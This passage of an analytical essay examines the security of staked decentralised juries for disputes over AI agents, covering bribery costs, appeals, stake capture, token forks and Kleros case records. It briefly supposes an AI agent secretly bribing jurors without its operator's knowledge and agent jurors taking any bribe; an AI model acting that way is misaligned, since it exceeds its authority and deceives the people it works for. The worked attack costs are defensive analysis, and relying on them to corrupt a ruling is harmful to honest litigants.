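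| 95% | 0.7% | $15 | $28 |

The attack is profitable until about 91 percent of jurors refuse the bribe. A mostly honest jury pool can still be worth attacking because a failed attack costs the operator little.

### Proving a vote to a briber

Commit-reveal hides votes from onlookers during voting, but a juror can still choose to reveal her own. The hash she committed is public, so if she shares her vote and the secret string behind it, anyone can recompute the hash to check her claim. Schuh calls this a receipt and says the court does not prevent it. Kleros describes two other ways to prove a vote. The juror can use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows how she voted without revealing the string, or she can sign a contract with herself that destroys a deposit if she votes any other way.

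Receipts cut the cost of buying a ruling with plain bribes by about half. Once the operator has bought one juror for 205 dollars, it can use a receipt to show a second juror that her vote will decide the case if the third stays honest. Her price then drops from 205 dollars to almost nothing.

The p+epsilon attack works without any receipt from the jurors. The briber pays after the ruling, when the court has already opened every vote.

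Kleros makes early receipts less reliable by letting jurors replace their commitments until the voting period ends and counting only the last one. Schuh's court doesn't allow this, but Schuh is considering a bounty based on another of Buterin's proposals. Anyone who obtained a juror's vote and string before the votes were opened could report them to the court, which would slash the juror and reward the informer. A briber could therefore use a juror's receipt to report her.

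In *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros*, an early designer of Kleros explains that a juror can avoid such penalties by using the self-destroying deposit, because she never discloses the string. Another participant adds that a contract can recognise only the kinds of proof its author thought of, while a person can be convinced by any kind. Kleros therefore planned to have human jurors decide whether someone had disclosed a vote too early. Even a perfect penalty would stop applying once the court opened the votes, so it would not prevent a p+epsilon attack.

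Receipt-free voting goes further, since a juror could never prove how she had voted. The operator could then tie a bribe only to the ruling, for example by promising to pay all three jurors if release wins. This would tempt jurors much less, because one who votes for release alone loses 205 dollars and receives no bribe. If she expects each colleague to vote honestly nine times in ten, the promised bribe has to exceed 911 dollars to tempt her. For three jurors, the total is over 2,700 dollars, more than the website is worth. The protection depends on jurors trusting each other, and if they expect their colleagues to give in, the bribe needed falls here too.

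In the same thread, Buterin says that voting schemes with this property exist but depend on a group of servers, some of which everybody has to trust. According to *Vitalik Buterin says obfuscation could unlock private onchain crypto voting*, he now thinks that indistinguishability obfuscation could one day remove the need for this trusted group, though it is still impractical. A staked jury has a problem that an election does not, because it pays jurors according to how they voted, so a juror's account balance can serve as her receipt.

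### Attempts so far

The earliest evidence comes from Doges on Trial, a 2018 Kleros pilot. People submitted pictures to a list of Shiba Inu dogs, and jurors ruled on any that somebody challenged. To attract attackers, Kleros offered 2 ether and a digital collectible to anyone who got a cat onto the list. LexDAO's *The Case of the 50 ETH Doge* reports that Kleros later raised the reward to 50 ether.

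One user, Tristan Roberts, posted a cat and offered jurors 0.3 ether to approve it. He told CoinDesk (2018) that he gave up because the bribes would have cost more than the prize. The totals in Kleros' *Doges on Trial* suggest that jurors earned 0.01 ether per vote, which would make his offer thirty times their pay. However, jurors also stood to lose part of their deposits. At least one cat apparently got onto the list, but CoinDesk doesn't say that bribery was the reason.

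Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* mentions p+epsilon attacks during the pilot and concludes that the pilot showed "a fair amount of resistance" to them. *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) calls p+epsilon "a theoretical attack", which overlooks these attempts.

The pilot is weak evidence for a court that judges AI agents. By late October 2018 only 49 addresses had deposited tokens, and many of their owners presumably wanted the experiment to succeed. Most disputes had an obvious answer, since nearly everyone can tell a cat from a dog. Jurors in such a case can expect the others to vote for that answer and an appeal to uphold it, which makes their votes more expensive to buy. They can be much less sure of either when the question is whether a trading agent took "moderate risk".

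In the best-known manipulation of a token vote, on UMA in March 2025, a holder used a large block of votes rather than bribes. But bribery has become easier to automate. *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (Soóki-Tóth, Seres and colleagues, 2025) presents three smart contracts that could bribe Ethereum's validators, who stake ether and run the computers that agree on its record. The contracts hold the briber's money and release it to any validator who proves they did what the briber asked, so neither side has to trust the other.

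Researchers estimated from network data, not a live attack, that replacing a recent entry in the record could take less than 0.09 ether in bribes, or about 334 dollars, even though validators had staked around 115 billion dollars in total. *Trustless Consensus Manipulation Through Bribing Contracts*, a summary of the work, notes that the estimate assumes a large enough share of validators would accept any bribe slightly larger than their normal reward.

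Validators are cheaper to bribe than jurors because they aren't slashed for the conduct in question and lose only a small reward. But in both systems, the total stake is a misleading measure of security. Schuh's pool may hold 100,000 dollars, but bribing two of its jurors still costs only 410 dollars.

Soóki-Tóth and colleagues suggest raising rewards for honest participation and paying people who expose a bribe. A staked jury could do both, though the parties would have to pay higher fees.

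### Who would bribe in the three disputes

In case A both sides have the same amount to gain. An operator that delivered an empty folder wants the 2,000 USDC, and so does a client who received a good website and wants it for free. For that amount, many people wouldn't bother to find three jurors and negotiate with them. A public promise takes less effort, especially for an operator that reuses the same deposit across disputes.

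In case B the operator has far more at stake. The bond needed to deter it from selling the client overpriced tokens was about 31,600 dollars, and a false ruling in its favour would save it the whole amount. A large bond therefore discourages cheating but also gives an operator caught cheating more reason to bribe the jury.

The votes may also be cheaper. If jurors expect each other to side with the client with probability 0.7, a vote for the operator costs 82 dollars instead of 205. The briber can also tell jurors he is only asking them to read "moderate risk" the way professionals do. If a juror trades for a living and sincerely thinks the mandate allowed every trade, the bribe would make up for the penalty on her honest opinion. She could accept the money without lying, so moral scruples would be a poor defence.

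The people with the most to gain in case C may not be parties to the dispute. A ruling that an agent deceived its client could hurt the model developer's business with every other customer, and a competitor might pay jurors to reach it. The 2,000 USDC held in escrow doesn't reflect either interest, so the court can't use it to estimate how large a bribe to expect. An agent that controls money could also offer a bribe itself, without its operator knowing.

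### Agents as jurors

Some human jurors would not take a bribe because they would never see the offer, would distrust it or would find it distasteful. But jurors may soon hand their votes to AI agents, which can search for offers all day and check that the money is there. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues expect validators to use software that watches for bribes and accepts any that clears a set threshold. An agent instructed to maximise its owner's earnings would do the same on a jury, accepting a bribe even if it paid only one dollar more than the honest vote.

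An agent can also be instructed or trained to refuse all bribes, and it might do so more consistently than a person would. But the court receives only a key and a vote, so it cannot check what instructions a juror gave her agent, and jurors who tell their agents to take bribes earn slightly more.

The attack can fail if all three jurors are copies of the same model. DanielVarga argues that players escape the trap if each takes into account that the others will reason the same way, and that this works best when they know they are copies of one program. A copy that expects the others to choose as it does is in effect choosing the verdict. Three votes for a refund and three for release both pay 5 dollars each, so the briber's promise no longer favours either side, and even a slight preference for the truth would decide the verdict. But if a briber finds an offer that one copy accepts, the other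 two will accept it as well.

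## Appeals, control of the stake, and how much a jury can safely decide

Two votes on a panel of three are cheap to buy, so staked juries rely on appeals to make corruption expensive.

### Who pays for an appeal

In Schuh's court, each appeal convenes a new panel with twice as many jurors as the last one, plus one. A case can go from 3 jurors to 7, then 15 and finally 31, whose ruling is final. The appellant pays the new panel's fees, an equal bond that is returned when the dispute ends, and 5 dollars towards the reserve for successful appeals. The total is 75 dollars for the first appeal, 155 for the second and 315 for the third.

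An appellant who overturns the first ruling recovers the bond and 10 dollars from the reserve, but the appeal still costs them a net 30 dollars. An appellant who fails loses 40 dollars. The client in case A has 2,000 dollars in dispute, so they should appeal even with a 2 percent chance of success.

These deposits are low because the jurors earn only 5 dollars each, which doesn't pay for reading the evidence. If each juror earned 75 dollars, enough to pay for an hour's reading, the three deposits would be 1,125, 2,325 and 4,725 dollars. The last is more than twice the price of the website, although about half of it is returned. Clients who need the upper panels may therefore be unable to afford them if fees are high enough to make jurors read.

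Lesaege and colleagues describe two ways of paying for appeals in Kleros. In the first, the appellant pays and gets no refund even after winning. In the second, both sides deposit the fees and the winner gets them back, but a side that fails to deposit loses by default. Under the second method, a rich operator could keep appealing until the client runs out of money. To prevent this, Kleros lets outsiders put up the deposit for either side and take the opposing backers' stake if their side wins.

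This works only when the backers disagree, because together they must also pay the jurors. Suppose the fees are 35 dollars, and the extra stake is 35 dollars for the previous winner's backers and 70 for the previous loser's. Backing the previous winner is then profitable if its chance of winning the appeal is above 50 percent, and backing the previous loser is profitable if its chance is above 75 percent. If everyone puts the loser's chance at 60 percent, no outsider will back either side, and a ruling that is probably wrong will stand.

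With appeals, a case that goes through all four panels of Schuh's court lasts about two weeks. Under ERC-8183, a client can get a refund once the job expires, so a client who has lost could appeal just to delay the final ruling until then. The first appeal costs 40 dollars. An operator would need to set the expiry date late enough to allow for every possible appeal.

### Predicting the last panel

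Every juror's pay depends on the final ruling, so a juror on the first panel who expects the case to be appealed to the last round does best to vote as she thinks the 31 jurors in that round will. She may therefore profit by voting honestly even if she knows that the operator has bribed the other two jurors on her panel.

But she has to expect an appeal. A lone dissenter needs a better than one in three chance of reversal. If later panels correct a false ruling nine times in ten, she must think the loser is at least 37 percent likely to appeal. In a small dispute she may reasonably doubt this and go back to predicting her two colleagues' votes.

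Kleros makes the last panel's ruling harder to predict by moving some appeals to a more general court. According to Lesaege and colleagues, such courts have more jurors and are harder to attack, but the jurors have less specialised knowledge. Under the General Court's policy, these jurors are supposed to uphold most earlier rulings, so in a difficult case about a trading mandate, the first panel could be trying to predict the ruling of a last panel that will defer to it.

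Schuh's court has a different weakness. According to Schuh, one random number determines the seats at every level, and the court fixes the list of eligible jurors at the same moment. Once that number is public, anyone can work out who would sit on the panels of 7, 15 and 31, so a briber could approach the last panel before the first has voted. Drawing a new random number for each appeal would prevent this.

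### The price of every panel

At 205 dollars a vote, bribing a majority of a panel of N jurors costs 205 × (N + 1)/2 dollars. If the client appeals every false ruling, an operator who bribes the first panel also has to bribe a majority of each appeal panel.

| Panel | Votes to buy | Cost of this panel | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 jurors | 2 | $410 | $410 |
| 7 jurors | 4 | $820 | $1,230 |
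| 15 jurors | 8 | $1,640 | $2,870 |
| 31 jurors | 16 | $3,280 | $6,150 |

The total is 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 votes, or 6,150 dollars, for a ruling worth 2,000. The attack stops being profitable at the third panel, so the client has to be willing to appeal twice.

But the operator could pay less than 6,150 dollars by letting the honest jurors rule against it three times, appealing each time, and bribing only the last panel. The appeals would cost it 260 dollars after refunds, bringing the total to 3,540 dollars. That is still too much for the website, but it is little more than half the formula's figure. A p+epsilon promise to the last panel would require a deposit of 5,610 dollars and cost nothing if it worked.

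The operator can also pay the client not to appeal, a strategy that Schuh concedes the court cannot prevent. If the operator has bought the first ruling for 410 dollars, a client who is 90 percent sure of winning on appeal would want about 1,770 dollars not to appeal. The total of 2,180 dollars would make the attack unprofitable. A client who is only 50 percent sure would accept 965 dollars, leaving the operator 625 dollars ahead. The attack is profitable whenever the client's confidence is below about 81 percent. If the client misses the 72-hour window or can't raise the deposit, the operator doesn't have to pay the client anything.

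The honest third juror also has a reason to appeal, because she has lost 200 dollars and a reversal would bring her 415. If she pays for the appeal herself, she ends up 385 dollars ahead if it succeeds and 240 behind if it fails, so appealing is worthwhile if she thinks the chance of success is above about 6 percent. Since Schuh's rules let anyone appeal, the operator would be wise to bribe her too. A court could strengthen this defence by lending dissenting jurors the deposit.

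### Buying the stake

An attacker can also control a panel without bribing jurors, by spreading its stake over enough keys to hold several seats. Condorcet's formula gives its chance of holding a majority, with its share of the stake in place of the jurors' accuracy. With 30 percent of the stake and three jurors, the chance is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 for exactly two seats plus 0.3³ for all three, or 0.216.

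| Attacker's share of the stake | 3 jurors | 7 jurors | 15 jurors | 31 jurors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 12.6% | 5.0% | 0.95% |
| 40% | 35% | 29% | 21% | 13% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% | 79% | 87% |

A larger panel is less likely to differ much from the pool by luck, which hurts an attacker who holds less than half of the stake and helps one who holds more. Kleros acknowledges in its FAQ that a minority holder may occasionally get two of three seats, but says that keeping a majority through the appeals would require a majority of the tokens.

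That protection again depends on the client appealing. If the client never appeals and the attacker appeals every loss, an attacker with 30 percent of the stake gets up to four tries and wins about 36 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent if there were no appeals. In Schuh's court, the attacker could also calculate the later panels in advance and appeal only when it would win.

Preventing a ruling takes less stake than winning one. At least two thirds of a panel must open their votes, so 11 silent jurors can block a panel of 31. An attacker with 40 percent of the stake would get at least 11 seats about three times in four. After three blocked attempts the case ends without a ruling, which would benefit a client who gets a refund when the job expires. Blocking all three attempts would cost the attacker at least 6,600 dollars in slashed stake.

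Schuh puts the cost of a majority at about half the pool's stake, or 50,000 dollars in a pool of 100,000. This is misleading if the stake is in USDC, because an attacker could deposit 150,000 dollars, which would give it 60 percent of the enlarged pool, and withdraw the money afterwards. Tying up that money for two weeks would cost about 290 dollars in interest at 5 percent a year. The attacker also risks losing 200 dollars for each seat if it fails, but it wins the last panel 87 percent of the time. Admitting only jurors with a credential would make this much harder. Stakes are also public, so a client could check for a sudden large deposit before filing.

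### A fall in the token's price

Kleros requires jurors to stake its own token, PNK, which an attacker would have to buy. Lesaege and colleagues expect the attacker's purchases to raise the price, and half of the tokens may not be for sale. After a false ruling, the price should fall because nobody wants a dishonest court, and the attacker's tokens would lose value.

The strength of this deterrent depends on how far the token's price falls. An attacker who spends $10 million on tokens and expects them to lose 30 percent of their value would attack for any gain above $3 million. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* that the fall has no fixed relation to what the attacker gains from a particular ruling, and that none of the lost value goes to the victims. Honest token holders also lose money when the price falls.

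The fall does even less to deter bribery. A juror who owns a thousandth of the tokens bears a thousandth of the loss, and if she thinks the bribe will succeed without her, she has no reason to expect that refusing it will prevent that loss.

### Splitting the token

The last resort is to split the court in two and leave the attacker with the half that nobody uses. Buterin (2015) explains in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* why a program needs this kind of help from people outside it. If 80 percent of voters choose an answer, people who know the true answer can tell whether the 80 percent or the other 20 percent are lying, but the program cannot determine this from the votes.

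In Buterin's proposal, a disputed vote produces two copies of the system, each with its own token. Each copy treats a different answer as correct and rewards the voters who gave it, so honest voters hold more of one token and liars hold more of the other. Users take future questions to the copy they trust, so its token should be worth more. Devices and autonomous agents that can't judge the answers themselves could use the token prices to choose a copy. Traders should easily choose between a copy that records the temperature in San Francisco as 20 degrees and one that records it as 4 billion.

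Splitting over every disagreement would exhaust everyone, so Buterin requires a deposit of 50P from anyone who wants to force a split, where P is the normal reward for a vote. An honest voter who forces a split earns 55P on the true copy if most voters lied, while a liar who forces one loses 60P if most told the truth. If the false copy soon becomes worthless, honest voting is the only equilibrium. Without the split, unanimous lying would be an equilibrium too.

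Augur, the betting platform, has a split of this kind. Once the bonds in a dispute are large enough, the token divides into one version per outcome, and every holder must choose a version (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2015). The Defiant puts the trigger at 2.5 percent of all tokens and reports on a live test, the Moon Fork, which began with a bet on NASA's Artemis II mission and gave holders two months to choose. The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi* describes a newer design that creates and auctions new tokens after a split, so a manipulator would have to buy a dominant share twice.

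The rules for bonds must account for a rich attacker who might want to cause splits. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) points out that somebody could dispute every provisional answer, including the true one, and recover all the lost bonds by backing the truth at the end. It proposes destroying part of the bonds each time, so that every such split costs money.

Kleros had no formal way to split in 2021, although nothing stopped its users from copying the court. Lesaege and colleagues proposed sending a case that has exhausted its appeals to a vote of all token holders. Each holder names an outcome and the smallest breakaway group they would join. Suppose holders of 60 percent of all tokens back the winning outcome. Among the rest, holders of 20 percent would leave with a group holding at least 10 percent of all tokens, holders of another 10 percent would require 30 percent, and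 holders of the last 10 percent would require 45 percent. The program first removes the holders who require 45 percent, since the losing side has only 40 percent. The remaining holders have 30 percent, which is enough for all of them, so they leave together. Kleros later announced a "Forking court" along these lines for its next version.

The thresholds exist because a close final vote may be honest. *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems* aims to let a minority escape an attacker without splitting the community over a case on which reasonable people differ. It rejects a split over every ruling because traders would have to study most of the recent cases to know which token to buy. That would bring back the problem of reading effort on a much larger scale.

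A split also does not help the client in case A. Even if the court splits in two, the escrow contract holds only one pot of 2,000 USDC and pays it out according to the court named in its code. Buterin accepts that splitting works only for systems that control nothing of value in the layer below them, which rules out an escrow. Lesaege and colleagues concede that the attacker still decides the case at hand. According to *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros*, an attack could therefore be profitable if the contracts already waiting for a ruling were worth more than the token.

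A split protects future users, provided outsiders can see who was right. They can easily check whether a folder is empty, but they would find it much harder to tell whether a trading agent took moderate risk or whether a model deceived its client. In those cases, the price of each token might simply reflect which ruling was more popular. Schuh's court has no split. Instead, each pool can have its own staking token, so capturing one pool doesn't give an attacker control of the others.

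### The value ceiling

The value ceiling is the most an attacker could gain from corrupting a ruling while still spending more than they gain. Schuh sets it at the cost of acquiring a majority of the stake or the cost of bribery, whichever is lower, and warns applications not to file disputes worth more. In the running example, the ceiling depends on which attacks are possible.

| Attack on case A | Approximate cost | When it works |
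|---|---|---|
| Deposit 150,000 USDC for two weeks | $290 in interest, plus penalties if it fails | Anyone can join the pool and the stake is in USDC |
| Bribe two jurors on the first panel | $410 | Nobody appeals |
| Bribe two jurors and pay the client to accept the ruling | up to $2,410 | The third juror doesn't appeal |
| Appeal three times and bribe only the last panel | $3,540 | The operator can afford the appeals |
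| Bribe a majority on every panel | $6,150 | The client appeals every time |

A court has to plan for the cheapest attack it can't rule out. A 2,000-dollar dispute is reasonably safe from bribery if the client watches the case, has money for two appeals and trusts the next panel. In case B, where the operator stands to lose a bond of about 31,600 dollars, none of these figures is high enough. To make bribing the last panel cost that much, the fee and slash would have to total nearly 2,000 dollars per juror, and jurors would risk almost all of it whenever they honestly disagreed with the majority.

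The ceiling also has to apply to all the cases an attacker can influence at once, taken together, because someone who controls 60 percent of a pool's stake can use it in every dispute the pool hears that week.

### Matching the stake to the gain

Liu and colleagues propose a protocol for prediction markets, where people bet on events, that calculates how much stake each dispute needs. A declared outcome stands unless somebody challenges it. If somebody does, the protocol uses the total value of open bets to estimate the largest possible gain from a false ruling, then divides that gain by the share of votes an attacker needs. If the gain is 650,000 dollars and a ruling takes 65 percent of the votes, voters must commit stake worth 1 million dollars. Anyone who forces a false ruling then has at least 650,000 dollars at risk.

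The vote goes ahead only if voters commit enough stake. They can use the same stake in several disputes, but the protocol limits the total it can back. For example, if two disputes each require 600 dollars, a voter with a stake of 1,000 dollars could meet either requirement alone, but could not meet both without other voters.

The protocol attracts voters with a fixed reward, which they share in proportion to their stake. Checking the evidence costs each voter the same regardless of her stake, so attracting a few large holders is cheapest. Suppose a dispute needs at least 1,000 dollars of stake and checking costs 4 dollars. If two voters hold 800 and 400 dollars, a reward of 12 dollars is enough, because the smaller holder receives a third of it, which covers her costs. If voters hold 100 dollars each, the protocol needs ten of them and a reward of 40 dollars. A protocol with low rewards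 therefore tends to have a small group of wealthy voters.

After the vote, the protocol pays out the bets at once but keeps the voters' stake locked. Anyone who thinks the ruling was false can post a bond and ask a trusted second tier to review it. The reviewer can slash the voters and compensate the victims, but the ruling stands. Liu and colleagues prove that no group of voters can profit from a false ruling if someone escalates every false ruling and the reviewer judges each one correctly.

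They tested the rewards in a simulation based on 3,029 disputed bets from the site Polymarket and the stakes of real UMA voters. Checking a bet cost an average of 20 cents in the scenario representing help from an AI model, 1 dollar in the one representing about 5 minutes of human work, and 4 dollars in the one representing about 20 minutes. For 99 percent of the bets that the protocol could admit, the necessary reward was at most about 20, 120 and 480 dollars in these three scenarios. In 24 further cases, the total available stake was too small, and the protocol would send such disputes straight to the second tier.

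These rewards look affordable, but the bets were mostly easier to judge than a dispute about an agent. In UMA's voting records, 54 percent of challenged claims were made before the event had happened. Rewards in the model also rise in proportion to the cost of checking. If each voter needed an hour at 60 dollars, as in case A, the figure of 480 would become 7,200. The model assumes that every participant checks the claim and learns the truth, so it leaves out jurors who guess. It also excludes ambiguous questions, including much of case B and the charge of deception in case C, because nobody can fairly slash a voter over a question that has no correct answer.

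The second tier brings back the trusted judge that staked juries were supposed to replace, and the jury is only as secure as that reviewer. If the reviewer catches only 80 percent of false rulings, the required stake in the example rises from 1 million to 1.25 million dollars. A corrupt reviewer could spare guilty voters or slash honest ones, and the prospect of compensation gives the losing side a reason to bribe the reviewer. For disputes about agents, somebody would have to choose a reviewer that both operators and clients trust, whether an arbitrator, a company or a public body. That seems easier than finding someone to hear every case, since the reviewer sees only the few cases that people appeal.

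### When the gain lies outside the contract

Liu and colleagues use open bets as a public estimate of what a false ruling is worth. A dispute about an agent has no such estimate, because the escrow shows only what the two parties can win from each other, and in case C someone else may gain the most.

Suppose the developer of the model in case C has 10,000 customers who each pay 50 dollars a month, and a finding of deception would drive away 5 percent of them. A ruling that clears the model is then worth 300,000 dollars a year to the developer, though the escrow holds only 2,000. The developer could bribe the first panel and pay the client the full price of the website to let the ruling stand. The size of the later panels would make no difference, because the client would have no reason to appeal.

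The developer might avoid the need for bribes by staging the dispute. A friendly client could make a serious-sounding accusation and submit weak evidence. Honest jurors would clear the model, at a cost of about 15 dollars in fees, and the developer could advertise the verdict.

A bought ruling can also affect later cases, because jurors who want to predict each other will look at past rulings. The first decision on whether a 30 percent loss counts as "moderate risk" could settle the next hundred cases. If each of those cases involved a bond like the one in case B, more than 3 million dollars would depend on a panel that an operator could buy for 410 dollars. The early cases in a new pool also have the fewest people watching them.

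A court could raise the slash for questions that affect many people, or send them to a trusted reviewer, but the parties have a strong incentive to hide any outside interest. It could also declare that its rulings settle only the payment in dispute and tell later jurors to ignore them. That would make a false precedent less valuable, but operators could no longer use past rulings to learn what their agents are allowed to do.

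## What Kleros and Aragon Court have shown

Kleros has decided more disputes than any other court that draws its jurors from a staked pool. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* described the total as "allegedly" over 1,000 in January 2022. *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) put it at over 1,500 in March 2023, and Kleros reported over 2,000 around the end of 2024. The highest published count is "2,500+", from an undated Kleros page for prospective business customers, probably written in 2025 or 2026.

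Aragon Court, which served organisations that ran themselves with Aragon's software, worked in much the same way but attracted few cases and had decided fewer than 50 by March 2023. One likely reason Kleros attracted more is that it built its own lists and registers, whose entries anyone can challenge, and so created much of the demand for its jurors. *Decentralized justice* (2023), a review written partly by Kleros staff, says that nobody actively maintains Aragon Court any longer. An AI agent's bond that relies on a particular court may likewise outlast that court.

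### What the disputes are about

The largest group of Kleros cases with a published count concerns the several public lists it runs, which attach names and descriptions to blockchain addresses so that people can see whose contract they are about to pay. In its review of 2025, Kleros counts 508 disputes in its Curation Court, about a fifth of all its cases, including 235 from that year. The lists had received more than 16,000 individual submissions, or about 31 for each dispute. The remaining cases include applications to a register of verified humans, token listings, escrow payments, insurance claims and grants, but the review doesn't give separate counts for them.

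Jurors have earned modest sums. Kleros' *The Justice Protocol*, in a 2024 copy of the court's website, says they had received more than 200,000 dollars. Over about 2,000 disputes, that is about 100 dollars per dispute, or 33 dollars a vote if each case had three votes. At a dollar a minute, that pays for about half an hour of reading. Appeals add votes, so the average per vote may be lower.

The review gives no figures for turnout, unanimous panels, appeals or reversals. Every vote is on the blockchain, so anyone could calculate them. But a high rate of unanimity would be hard to interpret, because jurors in disputes about these lists vote in the open and can copy earlier votes. In May 2026, Kleros (2026) reported that its token holders had approved a new Curation Court with hidden votes, but that a wrong setting had blocked its creation.

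### Arguments about the wording of a rule

Several of the cases that Kleros lists as famous depended on what a rule meant. In case 554, Kevin Owocki, founder of the funding platform Gitcoin, applied to join the register of verified humans. The register's policy required a "front-facing picture", but Owocki's showed him turned away from the camera at an angle. Somebody challenged the application. People argued at length about how far a face could turn and still count as front-facing, and one of them filmed an hour of street interviews on the question. The court eventually rejected the profile, and Owocki got onto the register with a second application.

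The register is meant to keep out fake and duplicate people, which was a reason to admit the applicant, but the jurors followed the wording of the policy and rejected him. This did little harm because he could apply again. An operator in case A who lost 2,000 USDC over the meaning of one word in a specification could not try again.

The jurors also read the rules strictly in case 82, about a token called Grid+. The exchange Ethfinex was using a Kleros list to decide which tokens to offer, and the rules required a third-party audit. Consensys Diligence had audited Grid+, but Grid+ had started as a project within Consensys. The jurors kept the token off the list, even though they apparently thought the project was legitimate.

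Case 92 arose from the Doges on Trial pilot, which offered 50 ether for getting a cat onto the list. One snowy picture went onto the list because nobody challenged it within the 24 hours allowed. The submitter then said it showed a cat and claimed the reward. Kleros refused to pay on the grounds that the picture did not "clearly display" a cat, as the rules required. The two sides took the dispute to Kleros jurors, who ruled against payment. The ruling may well have been right, but Kleros had written the rule, stood to lose the 50 ether and ran the court, and the jurors held its tokens. In ordinary arbitration, a party could object to an arbitrator with such close ties to the other side.

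A strict reading is probably the easiest for jurors to expect from each other, so these results fit the theory of focal points. But Kleros chose these cases because they were memorable, so they may not be typical.

### Two allegations of manipulation

Case 302 concerned a betting market on whether the United States would report at least 1,000 coronavirus deaths on any day in the first two weeks of July 2020. Sources gave different daily totals, and more than $2.5 million depended on the answer.

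During the dispute, an anonymous user, case302 (2020), published a file of arguments against the "no" side. Citing a forum comment, case302 wrote that someone who had posted a bond of 42 ether on "no" had also opened a second betting market, on how the jurors would rule. A juror could have bought shares in a "no" ruling and then voted for it. If shares cost 20 cents and paid a dollar on a "no" ruling, a juror with 1,000 shares would have gained 800 dollars. Such a market can work as a bribe without anyone approaching a juror, although jurors could bet on "yes" just as easily. The court ruled "yes", so if this was an attempt at manipulation, it failed.

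The insurance disputes of 2022 led to a more serious allegation. Unslashed sold insurance against losses on blockchains. Kleros' *How the UST Depeg Opened a New Chapter* explains that a claim succeeded automatically unless someone challenged it during a review period, in which case Kleros jurors decided it.

According to deepfivalue, in *The Kleros experiment has failed*, the customer in case 1170 bought insurance on 1 April, suffered a loss later that day and filed a claim on 6 April. Several days later, Unslashed published a policy that imposed a ten-day waiting period. The jurors had to decide whether the policy applied to insurance bought before it was published. Deepfivalue alleges that accounts belonging to a Kleros co-founder falsely told the jurors that the policy had been available earlier. The accounts then allegedly cast more than 51 percent of the votes in several rounds, all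 against the claim, while holding hundreds of ether in the pool that would have paid it. Deepfivalue was involved in the case and admits being biased.

The Kleros forum thread *Transparency report for $PNK* quotes a reply to the accusation. The person replying said they had seen that jurors were staking only a small share of all tokens, thought a hostile trader might exploit this, and encouraged people to stake more. The community member who quoted the reply found it reasonable, but he also saw a lot of evidence that someone on the core team had increased their stake in the court concerned. He asked why Kleros had neither announced this nor adopted a policy on trading by insiders.

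These reports don't establish who was defending the court and who was attacking it. On a blockchain, staking tokens to keep an attacker out looks the same as staking them to win a case. If one person did control most of the stake, appeals would have done little to help the customer, because larger panels favour a majority holder. Deepfivalue also describes case 1213, in which two of the same accounts allegedly voted against a claim because the customer had not proved ownership in time. The claim succeeded on appeal but, if that description is accurate, only because one of these large holders changed its vote.

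Kleros has also reported a successful defence against a proposed list of transactions that would have diverted 46 ether from the organisation behind the register of humans. Kleros says that developers and community members were monitoring such proposals, and that one of them noticed this one in time to submit a rival list and won the attacker's deposit.

### Nobody knows how often the jurors are right

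Schwartzbach found no study of Kleros's error rate in 2020, and there still doesn't appear to be one. Published figures cover the number of cases, how long they take and what jurors earn. According to Kleros's business page, organisations honoured 100 percent of rulings and none of the cases went on to a court or regulator. This is some evidence of compliance but not of accuracy, since a customer who has lost 60 dollars may accept a wrong ruling because a lawsuit would cost more.

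A few cases can be partly compared with an outside source. In cases 16, 62 and 89, jurors kept a token called Baer off the Ethfinex list after people showed that its chief technology officer was invented. Those people had telephoned Oxford University and learned that his supposed research group did not exist. A few months later, the Chinese government classified the project as a Ponzi scheme.

In Argentina, jurors ruled unanimously on a car accident dispute based on a real case. Ast, who runs Kleros, reports that their ruling and reasoning matched the court's. Comparing jurors' rulings with a court's is a good way to test a jury, but one case is far too few. With a hundred cases, researchers could estimate an agreement rate of around 80 percent to within about eight percentage points. This would measure agreement with judges, who also make mistakes but were not paid to predict the jurors'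 rulings.

The largest comparison so far uses AI models. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, a Wolters Kluwer article by Ast and two colleagues, describes how they gave two models 99 disputes between the cryptocurrency exchange Lemon and its customers, which human jurors had already decided. Claude Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer in 14 cases and ChatGPT 5.5 in three, and the jurors' results were closer to Claude's. Agreement between a model and a jury doesn't show that either is right. If the jurors sided with Lemon about as often as Claude did, a juror could have matched about 86 percent of the rulings by always voting for the company without reading the cases.

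### Kleros 2.0 and the Argentine pilots

The Lemon disputes were the first cases in Kleros 2.0, a new version of the court. It runs on Arbitrum One, a network that is cheaper to use than Ethereum but relies on it for security. Different courts will be able to use different modules for choosing jurors, counting votes and paying rewards. Kleros has studied rules that put less of a juror's stake at risk when a case is ambiguous, which would help honest dissenters. It plans to move all its stakes and cases to version 2.0 once it is secure. But in May 2026 the new version was still in beta, and the team had only begun to specify the court that would let a minority split away after an attack.

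Lemon lets customers who are unhappy with its support staff take their complaint to Kleros jurors, and has promised to honour the jurors' decision. By the end of 2025 the jurors had decided nearly 120 such cases. Public bodies have sent far fewer. The consumer protection office in the city of Junín had used Kleros for nearly 15 cases, and a local court in Lavalle, Mendoza Province, for three.

The Lavalle pilot differs a good deal from an open court of anonymous stakers. According to Ast's presentation, an AI system anonymises the file, a jury of Mendoza citizens gives a reasoned ruling, and a judge can adopt or override it. The jurors therefore advise the judge, who remains responsible for the decision.

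Argentina's consumer authority went further in August 2025 with Resolution 893/2025. Private bodies that meet its conditions and gain government approval can now handle complaints against companies that have opted in, and a ruling becomes binding if the consumer accepts it. Kleros says this gives rulings "legal force comparable to that of traditional court decisions", but the resolution doesn't cover companies that stay out. In February 2026, Kleros (2026) reported that it had added a module for Argentine consumer disputes, restricted to jurors who meet an entry requirement, and had tested its first dispute in which jurors needed a non-transferable digital credential. Kleros seems to rely more on knowing something about its jurors as it gets closer to official recognition.

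### Would a court enforce a ruling?

The winner of a case needs a court only to reach money outside the escrow, such as an operator's bank account. If the operator is abroad, the winner usually has to rely on the 1958 New York Convention on arbitral awards.

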